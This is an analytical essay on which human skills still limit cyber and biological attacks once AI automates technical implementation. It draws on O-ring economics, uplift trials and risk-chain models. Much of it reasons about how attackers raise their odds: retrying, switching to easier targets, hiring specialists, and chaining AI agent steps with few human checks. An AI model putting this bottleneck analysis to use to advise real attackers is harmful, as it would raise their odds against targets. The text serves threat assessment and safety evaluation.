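# Which Human Skill Remains the Binding Constraint When AI Automates Attack Implementation

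## What is a binding constraint, and which human skills could be one?

In economics, a binding constraint is the shortage that most holds an economy back. The idea also applies to cyberattacks and biological attacks, now that AI can do a good deal of attack implementation. This is the technical work that turns a plan into a working attack, such as writing code or carrying out laboratory work. AI is much further along with coding than with laboratory work. In both fields, if AI does the technical work, the binding constraint is whichever of the things the attacker must still provide would help the attack most if the attacker had slightly more of it.

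For most of the history of computing, breaking into a system required understanding it. Schneier on Security's essay *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (July 2026) recalls that seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but such an attack did take skill. Later, "script kiddies" gained the ability to attack systems without that skill, by running tools that other people had written and that they did not understand. AI widens this gap between skill and ability, but the essay also notes that AI systems still do better in the hands of skilled attackers. Some part of human skill therefore still matters, and the difficulty is finding out which part.

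### The stages of an operation

An operation must get through a series of stages, from choosing an aim to achieving the effect. Security analysts call this series a kill chain. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to set out the kill chain for each threat, along with the tools, skills and resources the attacker would need. It warns that the critical bottleneck can be at any stage.

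Besides skills, an attacker needs money, time, computing power, a motive and sometimes materials. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that help with planning a physical attack does not remove the need to acquire materials, build the physical means and deploy them undetected. When materials are missing, no skill is the binding constraint, however poor the attacker's skills. Attackers can also partly substitute one input for another, for example by using money to hire skilled people or by taking more time to allow for failed attempts.

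Motive differs from the other candidates because it used to be found mostly in people who lacked skill. Schneier on Security argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives them their skills also gives them a professional ethic. If that is right, skill and motive were scarce only in combination, and a tool that gives people the ability without the training removes an unintended safeguard.

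### What makes a constraint binding

The economic definition comes from *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005), which was written to help governments choose among reforms. Each distortion in an economy has a value, λ, which measures how much welfare would rise if the government reduced that distortion slightly. The most binding constraint is the distortion with the largest λ, which need not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for growth if the country's firms see nothing worth investing in.

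Carried over to attacks, the binding constraint is the input whose small improvement would raise the chance of success most. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, supply the arithmetic. In their model an attack succeeds only if every required stage succeeds, so the chance of success is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given that the attacker got through all the earlier ones. Raising one stage's chance by a small amount raises P by that amount multiplied by P/p. The smaller p is, the larger the gain, so an equal improvement is worth most at the least reliable stage. (Economists use the same multiplication in O-ring production, a model in which one bad task ruins the whole.)

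Finding the binding skill takes more than finding the weakest stage, for two reasons. First, attackers can get through some stages in more than one way. Anterola and colleagues give the example of getting into a network, where the attacker can either deceive a person or exploit a software flaw. If each route works 30 percent of the time, independently of the other, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51 percent. An attacker who is very bad at one can still use the other, so the missing skill may not bind at all. Second, the same skill can help at several stages. A skill that helps a little at six stages can easily be worth more than one that helps a lot at a single stage.

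The model also covers only part of the harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. A skill that matters little to any single attempt can still limit how many attempts one person can run at once.

The binding constraint need not be the last task a human still performs or the rarest skill in the population, though people often confuse it with these. Suppose a bakery owner buys a machine that mixes, shapes and bakes the bread. Loading the van is the last manual job left, but almost anyone can do it. Only a handful of technicians in the country can service the oven, but one of them has a contract with the bakery and comes when called. The binding constraint is the owner's skill at deciding each evening how many loaves to bake the next day. Plenty of shopkeepers are good at this, but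 this owner is not, so most days the shop either sells out by ten or throws away a third of the bread.

Suppose a bakery makes a profit only on days when the loading, the oven and the order all go right. If the loading goes right on 99 days in 100, the oven on 98 and the order on 40, the bakery makes a profit on about 39 days in 100. One more good order in every 100 would add nearly one profitable day. One more good day of loading would add only about 0.4, and loading could then improve no further. The order is the binding constraint, and getting it right is a common skill that has nothing to do with baking.

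It is easy to make the same mistake about attacks. A person who approves an AI system's next step may be doing the only human work left in an operation, but that doesn't show that a better approver would make the operation more likely to succeed. A rare skill stops being the binding constraint once the attacker can hire someone who has it or get a machine to do the same work.

### The candidate skills

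Six human skills are plausible candidates once AI does the implementation.

- Judgement is deciding what is worth doing and which risks to accept. It includes the decision to give up.
- Orchestration is linking separate steps, tools and AI agents into one working operation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a study of 832 accounts that the AI company had banned for malicious cyber activity, treats it as a more durable mark of a dangerous user than the number of techniques. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.
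- Verification is telling whether an AI's output is right before acting on it. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, partly because they can evaluate its answers.
- Hands-on tacit skill is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by practice or from other people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* counts it among the significant barriers that remain for non-experts, while also citing an analysis that considers such barriers overstated.
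- Organising and trusting other people means finding accomplices, dividing the work and keeping anyone from cheating or informing on the rest.
- Cash-out is turning stolen data or access into usable money. Attackers who do not want money need an equivalent: a spy agency, for instance, has to make some use of the files it steals.

These six parts overlap and vary in size. Verification applies wherever an AI produces something, while cash-out comes at the end and only in some operations. Some parts are also easier to study than others. Judgement is especially hard to study because researchers normally give participants a goal, which removes the decision that judgement consists of.

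### Four kinds of attacker

The answer also depends on whether the attacker is a lone novice, a lone expert, a criminal group or a state. Here, a novice is someone without training in the field, and an expert is someone with advanced training or professional experience in it.

A lone novice has almost none of the six skills, so AI has the most to add, but the novice is also badly placed to notice when the AI is wrong. A lone expert can check the work within one field and probably has the hands-on skill, but is short of time and of knowledge outside that field. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge such gaps. A criminal group that can already buy technical work is more likely to be limited by trust and cash-out. A state can pay for nearly everything, so its main remaining constraints are judgement and the coordination of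 a large organisation. These are expectations rather than findings, but they make a single answer for all attackers unlikely.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI companies' own thresholds for cyber risk mostly concern help to low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these groups may be able to do the most harm.

The importance of weaker attackers depends on how many steps an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal *Health Security*, models biological risk as a series of independent steps. It assumes that there are few powerful actors and very many weak ones, and that an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. When there are many steps, the likely perpetrator of any event is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls,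 weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

A made-up case shows why. A weak actor has a 50 percent chance of completing each step, a strong actor has a 90 percent chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35 percent of the time, while the hundred weak actors together can expect about 0.1 successes. Over three steps, the strong actor succeeds 73 percent of the time, and the weak actors together can expect more than twelve successes. An AI that reliably handles several stages has much the same effect as shortening the chain. The paper also finds that when steps are unequal, the most difficult one limits actors most, which agrees with the arithmetic above. Both results come from assumed curves rather than records of real events, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

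### Uplift, and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the next best resource, usually the internet. An uplift figure means little unless we know who was tested and what the AI was compared with. The same AI might greatly improve a novice's results and barely change an expert's, and it will look far more useful when compared with having no resources than with having a search engine.

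Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND has used it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute has tied it to what bad actors could do, and that OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has meant the change from one model version to the next. Company thresholds vary in the same way. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold states a comparison, "without generative AI", while Anterola and colleagues find none in either of OpenAI's two cyber thresholds. Amazon's, which Frontier Model Forum reproduces, covers help to a moderately skilled actor beyond what other public research or tools would give, so it specifies both a population and a comparison. Many thresholds also require the uplift to be "significant" or "meaningful", and Frontier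 Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves what that means.

The kind of AI a person has also matters. A chatbot advises a person, who then acts, while an agent carries out the steps itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. A chatbot's user has to carry out every step, so a clumsy or ignorant user can spoil good advice. An agent removes that obstacle, but it also removes a check, since, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, its failures can cause harm before anyone can intervene. Evidence about people with chatbots is therefore a poor guide to what the same people could do with agents.

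The cleanest way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare the results. Random assignment keeps keener or cleverer people from collecting in one group, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the AI. A benchmark, by contrast, scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, without human participants. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised controlled trial for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 participants, both novices and people with technical backgrounds, and let half of them use AI.

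Trials can also mismeasure uplift. Control groups in studies of chemical and biological risk usually have internet access, and the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Either gives the control group some of the treatment, which tends to make uplift look smaller than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also cautions that an average effect near zero may hide large gains for some participants and losses for others.

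The overall success rate is not enough to identify a binding constraint. Two groups can fail equally often but at different stages, because they lack different skills. Aguirre and colleagues recommend focusing measurement on the key bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

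## What happens to the other tasks when one task becomes cheap?

When one task becomes cheap, the value of doing the others well can change by an amount that depends on how the tasks combine. Economists have worked this out mainly for firms, because they want to know what automation does to jobs and wages. Their reasoning applies to an attack only insofar as its stages combine the way a firm's tasks do.

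### Three ways to combine tasks

Suppose each task has a quality between 0 and 1, where 1 means no mistakes. The simplest way to score the whole is to average the qualities. The tasks are then substitutes, just as a good history result makes up for a bad chemistry result in a student's overall exam mark. Another way is to multiply the qualities, as in O-ring production and the formula for an attack's chance of success. The strictest way is to take the minimum, so that the worst task sets the score for the whole.

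All three have a place on one scale, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily more of one input makes up for less of another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that a cost-minimising firm uses when their relative price changes by 1 percent.) The elasticity is infinite for the average, 1 for the product and 0 for the minimum. Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, covers the whole scale with a single formula:

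Y = (average of all zᵢ^η)^(1/η)

Here each z is the amount or quality of one input, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − η). When η is 1, Y is the ordinary average. When η is 0, Y is the geometric mean, which for five tasks is the fifth root of the product of the five z values. As η falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smallest z.

The worst task lowers the combined score more when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is lower. Five tasks with qualities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.42, but their combined score is 0.34 at an elasticity of 1, 0.26 at one half and 0.1 at zero.

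### Kremer's O-ring model

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built the best-known model in which qualities multiply. Its name comes from the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. In the model, a worker's quality q at a task is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, once the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95 percent chance of perfect work and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. It can also mean work that always costs the product 5 percent of its value. Leaving out capital such as machinery, expected output is

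E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB

where n is the number of tasks and B is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent of one another, and that quantity cannot replace quality: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one. (Jones describes the model as having an elasticity of zero. That is right for the number of workers, since every task needs its own, but the qualities multiply, so for them the elasticity is 1.)

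Small differences in quality compound across tasks. In a process with ten tasks, workers with a q of 0.95 preserve about 60 percent of the maximum value, and workers with a q of 0.99 preserve about 90 percent, so being 4 percent better at each task raises output by half.

A worker's quality also matters more when the other tasks go well. Raising one worker's q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.09 to the product if the other tasks multiply to 0.9, but only 0.03 if they multiply to 0.3. Firms with good staff will therefore pay the most for another good worker, so people of similar skill end up working together. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks, though he acknowledges that such facts may have other causes.

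For the same reason, bottlenecks reduce output by more than their size suggests. If everyone in an economy became half as good at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output would fall by 75 percent. The reward for skill at every other task would also fall by 75 percent, so people would have less reason to learn those tasks. Automating a badly done task raises the reward for quality at every other task. The economist David Autor made this argument in 2015, writing that better machines at some steps increase the value of the steps humans still do. The review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage.

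Kremer also considers tasks done in a fixed order, where workers can spot a ruined product before wasting more work on it. The best workers then go to the last stages, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the rest was good enough.

These results change if one person can cover for another. When a second pilot can take over from the first, each pilot's skill matters less if the other is good, and it is best to pair the strongest pilots with the weakest. The situation is similar for an attacker with two independent routes through a stage.

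### A five-stage example

Suppose an operation has five stages with the same invented qualities as before, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the stage at 0.1 is implementation. AI then raises implementation to 0.9 and leaves the other stages unchanged. The table shows the result under each way of combining the stages, followed by two possible further improvements of the same size.

| | Average | Product | Minimum |
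|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.42 | 0.0048 | 0.1 |
| AI raises implementation to 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.0432 | 0.3 |
| Next, implementation rises to 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.0480 | 0.3 |
| Or instead, the 0.3 stage rises to 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.0576 | 0.4 |

If the stages multiply, AI makes success nine times as likely, although the operation still fails more than 95 percent of the time. Perfecting implementation would then raise the chance of success by only 11 percent, while the same gain of 0.1 at the weakest remaining stage would raise it by a third. If the result equals the minimum across stages, perfecting implementation would add nothing. If it equals the average, both improvements are worth the same, as they were before AI, so no stage is more binding than another.

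In the product, the constraint moves because improving the other stages now adds more to the chance of success, while improving implementation adds the same amount as before. Before AI, raising the 0.3 stage by 0.1 would have added 0.0016. Afterwards it adds 0.0144, nine times as much. Raising implementation by 0.1 adds 0.0048 in both cases, which was the largest gain from any stage before AI and is now the smallest.

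The success probabilities of the other four stages multiply to 0.048, so however good AI becomes at implementation, this attacker cannot succeed more than 4.8 percent of the time unless at least one of those stages improves.

### Where the freed time goes

The example holds the other four stages fixed, but a person who no longer does the implementation has more time for them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this to Kremer's model. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, and more time on a task means higher quality. A machine can take over any task at a given quality, and the worker then spreads the saved time over the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

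Suppose a person divides one unit of time equally among five tasks. The quality of each task equals the share of time it gets, and output is the product of the five qualities, so output is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If a machine takes over one task and does it as well as the person did, the person can give each of the other four 0.25. Output rises to 0.2 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.00078, an increase by a factor of (5/4)⁴, or about 2.4. Output would rise slightly even if the machine's quality were only 0.09, less than half the person's.

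As the person concentrates on fewer tasks, they do each one better, so it becomes harder for a machine to improve on their work. Once machines with a quality of 0.2 have taken over three tasks, the person does each of the remaining two at a quality of 0.5. Giving a fourth task to another such machine would lower output by a fifth, even though the person could then do the last task perfectly.

Automation can also happen several tasks at a time, because automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. In this example, the first machine adds 1.4 times the original output, the second adds 2.2 times and the third 1.6 times. If each machine costs 1.5 times the original output to rent, one machine loses money but three together make a profit. As the rent falls past about 1.8 times the original output, the best choice jumps from no machines to two. A steady fall in the cost of AI can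 therefore have no visible effect for a while and then change several tasks at once.

Partial automation makes the remaining human tasks worth more, so the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that if a job's tasks are complements, the usual measures of its exposure to AI will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because they in effect average over the tasks, and the job's bottlenecks matter more than that average.

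That gain in value may not last. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible. The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that firms gain most from automating the last manual task in a job. A firm that automates one task out of twenty still pays a worker for the other nineteen, but automating the last one eliminates the wage. So a task can become more valuable to do by hand and more attractive to automate at the same time.

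### Why the order of tasks matters

The focus mechanism does not depend on the order of the tasks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) put the tasks in sequence and work out when a person should check the AI's output. One of their examples is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps in one run, with the data scientist checking only the report. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain, and nobody checks the output of its earlier steps.

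A chain of AI steps can be checked once at the end, however long it is, but each added step makes an error more likely. Suppose AI gets each of three consecutive steps right 90 percent of the time, and a human check takes ten minutes and always catches a mistake. When a check fails, the AI redoes the work that was checked, which takes no human time. Checking after every step takes about 33 minutes on average, since each step needs 10/0.9 minutes. Checking only at the end takes an average of 10/0.9³ minutes, or about 14.

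Now suppose a person can do the middle step by hand in eight minutes, while having AI do it and checking the result takes 11. It is still better to give the step to AI, because doing it by hand splits the chain between the steps on either side and raises the total time from 14 minutes to about 30.

In this example, chaining becomes faster than checking each step separately once the AI's reliability at each step passes about 58 percent. At 50 percent, a chain would take 80 minutes and separate checks would take 60. Demirer and colleagues use thresholds like this to explain why improvements in AI may bring little benefit at first and then abruptly change how work is organised. They also expect larger gains where the steps that AI does well are next to one another, since scattered steps each need their own check.

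Demirer and colleagues' evidence comes from office work and other ordinary occupations. They combined human ratings of which tasks AI can do with data from Anthropic on which tasks people actually use AI for. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring ones. AI did a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it were scattered, even after they accounted for the number of such steps. For most occupations they had to use a language model to put the tasks in order, but they found the same patterns in business processes whose order practitioners had written down. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways that the ratings miss. Comparing similar steps across workflows partly addresses this problem.

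If attackers can chain stages in the same way, they will need to check output less often, but each check will cover more work. A person who cannot tell whether the final output is right gains much less from the chain, because the calculation above assumes that the check works.

Automating some tasks may also affect how well people do the rest. *Workflows and Automation* models jobs in which doing one task makes people better at related ones. Automating the first few of these related tasks raises output only a little, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the others. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more.

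In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) asks whether people can acquire judgement without the routine work that AI now does for them. He cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths. Doctors working without AI found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of procedures before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so something else may have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, people's skill at checking could decline just as that skill becomes more important.

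### Weak links in a whole economy

Growth economists apply the same ideas to entire economies and call the scarce tasks weak links. They often use computing as an example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

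Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At any elasticity below 1, one scarce task limits an economy's output even if every other task is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti find support for a low elasticity in the share of American business income that goes to computers, which reached about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so many more of them that the share would have risen.

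Autor gives a formula for what happens when one task becomes infinitely productive. If the task accounts for a share s of costs and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely productive AI in software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. At 0.3, the gain would be under 1 percent, and at 0.9 it would be about 20 percent. The gain grows without limit as the elasticity approaches 1.

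In the five-stage example, implementation runs into a ceiling even though the elasticity is 1, because the quality of a stage cannot exceed 1. An economy has no such limit on software, since it can always produce more.

Much therefore depends on the elasticity a modeller chooses. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find conditions under which AI research leads to explosive growth, but Autor points out that they assume an elasticity of 1 between tasks within each sector, which rules out bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti defend their lower figure with published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit. The estimates describe lawful industries, and an attack could have a quite different elasticity.

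Bottlenecks also tend to attract resources. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, workers weaken the bottleneck by moving to the tasks that AI cannot do, and it lasts longer if they move slowly. Jones's earlier work on poor countries likewise found that complementarity often mattered less than one might expect, because producers can find substitutes. A criminal group does the same when it moves its programmers to other work or hires for the stage that is holding it back.

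Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much of past growth came from extending automation to new tasks. If American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, while those machines improved as they actually did, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little weight. But weak links explain the general result that better machines for the same tasks bring diminishing returns, and most of the gain comes from using machines for more tasks. This suggests that an attacker would gain more from AI that becomes adequate at a neglected stage than from AI that becomes superb at implementation.

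In their simulations, the last weak links can hold back an economy for decades. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only because machines have taken over the last human tasks by then. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve.

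Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since damage to one link can seriously harm everything that depends on it. An attacker has to complete every stage of an operation, but the target may also depend on every one of its parts, so breaking one may be enough.

### Where the constraint moves next

In the models, when tasks are complements, improving the weakest one shifts the constraint to another task and makes that task more valuable to improve. The models don't determine which task becomes the new constraint. In the five-stage example it is the stage at 0.3, but only because the example assigns that stage the lowest number. If its true quality were 0.45, the constraint would move to the stage at 0.4. The same would happen if AI improved both implementation and the 0.3 stage, or if the attacker used the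 time saved on implementation to get better at the 0.3 stage.

Automating one task can raise or lower the skill needed for the remaining work. Gans describes research by Autor and Neil Thompson showing that the effect depends on which tasks the machine takes over. When software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify for it, but when a machine takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do the rest. Implementation has usually been an expert part of an attack, so automating it could allow many more people to carry out attacks, unless one of the remaining stages is just as hard for them.

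## How well do production models fit attacks?

The O-ring production model fits an attack best when the attacker has one attempt, must personally complete every stage, and faces a target that does not react. Real attackers can often try again and often need not complete every stage themselves, and many targets react. These differences change the chance of success, and some also change which skill is the binding constraint.

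### Trying again

In the five-stage example, AI raised the chance of success from 0.0048 to 0.0432, but both figures are for a single attempt. If an attacker makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability P, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 21 percent before AI and 89 percent afterwards. For an even chance, the attacker needs about 144 attempts before AI and about 16 afterwards. The human stages also matter less to an attacker who can keep trying. They cap the chance of success at 4.8 percent per attempt, but at that rate the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 91 percent.

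The formula fails if attempts share a cause of failure. Suppose half of all attackers have a misunderstanding that makes every attempt fail, and the other half succeed at twice the average rate. The average success rate per attempt is unchanged, but after AI only 49 percent of attackers succeed at least once in 50 attempts. More attempts cannot help the first group unless they find out what they are doing wrong, which takes verification.

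It also fails if someone notices the attempts. A failed attempt may expose the attacker and end the campaign, or an active defender may respond by making the stages harder. The table shows how much difference this makes over 50 attempts.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 50 independent attempts | 21% | 89% |
| Half of attackers can never succeed | 19% | 49% |
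| Each failure has a 10% chance of ending the campaign | 5% | 31% |
| Each failure makes the next attempt 10% less likely to succeed | 5% | 35% |

In the last two rows, attempts beyond 50 add almost nothing after AI. An attacker in that position gains more from avoiding notice or knowing when to stop than from persisting.

An attacker who expects to make $10,000 from a success can afford to spend up to $48 on each attempt before AI and up to $432 afterwards. AI can also make each attempt cheaper, so targets that were not worth attacking may become worth it. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes this possibility for businesses.

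A large part of the difference between much cybercrime and biology is how easily an attacker can retry. A criminal who sends fraudulent messages can try thousands of people, and most failures do little harm to the criminal. In biology, each attempt uses up materials and weeks of work, and any purchase or accident could be noticed. Some cyber operations are similarly hard to retry. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files has only one target, which may tighten its security after the first failure.

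AI might help biologists finish projects in fewer rounds of trial and error. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) found too little published evidence to say how many fewer, partly because researchers who compare an AI method with a traditional one often give both the same number of rounds.

An attacker can sometimes repeat a single stage, which helps far more than repeating the whole operation. In the five-stage example after AI, five attempts at the whole operation give a 20 percent chance of success, while five attempts at each stage give a 74 percent chance. If the 0.5 stage allows only one attempt, the 74 percent falls to 38 percent, and that stage becomes the binding constraint even though two others are less likely to succeed on any one try. Raising it by 0.1 would add about 8 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while raising the 0.3 stage by 0.1 would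 add about 4. A skill can therefore be the binding constraint because the attacker gets only one chance to use it, as when approaching a possible accomplice who may refuse and go to the police.

### Getting round a weak stage

An attacker who is bad at something may be able to pay someone else to do it, and criminals have long had markets for such services. If a specialist raises the 0.3 stage to 0.9, the attack's overall chance of success triples to 13 percent. But the specialist may be a fraud or an informer. If a bad deal ruins the operation, hiring improves the odds only when the specialist has more than a one in three chance of being genuine. An attacker who hires a specialist therefore depends on a different skill, judging whom to trust.

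Choosing an easier target can improve the odds at every stage at once. If it halves the chance of failure at each of the five stages, the attack's overall chance of success rises from 4.3 percent to 29 percent. Criminals who will take money from any victim can switch targets this way, but someone with a grievance against one company cannot.

AI can also move attackers the other way, towards larger, more valuable and better defended victims. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call this target uplift in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It complicates the evidence, because attackers who use AI to take on harder targets may do much more harm without succeeding more often.

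The attacker may also settle for a cruder result. Someone who steals a company's data to embarrass it can publish the data and skip cash-out. If cash-out is the stage with a 0.3 chance of success, dropping it raises the overall chance from 4.3 percent to 14 percent. A person who only wants to do harm may change methods altogether. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which reports practitioners' views on why biological attacks are rare, notes that AI's help with planning and operations makes other kinds of attack easier too. The skill requirement that limits biological attacks may therefore do little to hold back someone who would accept a simpler weapon.

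### Weak and strong attackers

The value of a small improvement also depends on how capable the attacker already is. The risk chain model that Sandberg and Nelson published in *Who Should We Fear More* in 2020 helps to show by how much. Suppose a chain has N links, each with a chance p of success, and AI adds a small amount d to every link. The chance of completing the chain then rises by a proportion of roughly

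N × d/p

The proportional gain is larger for weak actors because their p is smaller. In the earlier ten-step case, with a hundred weak actors at 50 percent per step and one strong actor at 90 percent, adding 5 percentage points to every step multiplies each weak actor's chance of success by 2.6 and the strong actor's by 1.7. The weak actors' combined expected successes rise from 0.10 to 0.25. The strong actor's rise from 0.35 to 0.60, a larger absolute gain, and the strong actor remains the more likely source of a successful attack.

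Larger improvements favour weak actors, because strong ones have little room left to improve. Even if the strong actor were certain to succeed at every link, its overall chance of success would rise by a factor of only 2.9. If AI raised the weak actors' chance to 70 percent on each link, the hundred of them together could expect 2.8 successes.

The S-shaped curve in Sandberg and Nelson's model is steepest in the middle. If AI works like a little extra power for everyone, it will change each link more for people of middling ability than for complete novices or top professionals.

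Multiplying average success rates is also misleading because attackers differ. Suppose half of all attackers complete each of five stages 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The average at every stage is 50 percent, and multiplying the five averages gives about 3 percent. But about 30 percent of attackers complete all five stages, because the same people tend to succeed each time. Researchers who test each stage on a different group of volunteers and multiply the results could therefore underestimate how many attackers would complete every stage.

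*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* applies the risk chain to AI by pairing each scenario with a version in which the attacker uses AI. Both versions have the same steps, because AI tools in 2024 could not reliably replace any of them. If AI starts to replace steps, weak actors will gain ground, as they do whenever the chain gets shorter. The paper acknowledges that nobody has the data to put numbers on the steps. The chance of success and the size of the harm are also not independent, since a more ambitious plan may fail more often and do more damage when it works.

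Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that the links are far from equally difficult. He argues that in any attempt to cause a global biological catastrophe, one step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier, and that only an actor with very large resources could complete it. If a weak actor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing one step, a single attempt has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, however much AI helps with the other steps. However, Montague's estimate of the difficulty rests on theoretical argument because empirical data are missing.

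*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes the opposite view, placing most of the risk with poorly resourced actors. It attributes the rarity of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and predicts that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The disagreement is partly about motive, which the arithmetic cannot settle, and partly about whether AI can make the hardest step easier. Nelson herself has since warned, in an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that concentrating on lone attackers leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined" (quoted in Mauroni, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*).

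### Measuring stages by their cost

Google DeepMind's method for finding bottlenecks uses costs instead of chances of success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it drastically lowers the cost of stages that used to be expensive, slow or highly skilled. They distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

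To find the costly stages, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the working days and direct expenses needed to repeat each stage of thirteen past high-impact attacks. The experts assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days to money using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 percent of the total cost.

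Preparing the means of attack took 36 percent of the cost on average and was a bottleneck in nine cases. Researching the target took 19 percent and was a bottleneck in seven. Achieving the final aim took 18 percent, or 11 percent without one unusually expensive case. On these averages, AI that made preparation free would still leave almost two thirds of the cost, so a collapse in the cost of attacks would require savings at several stages.

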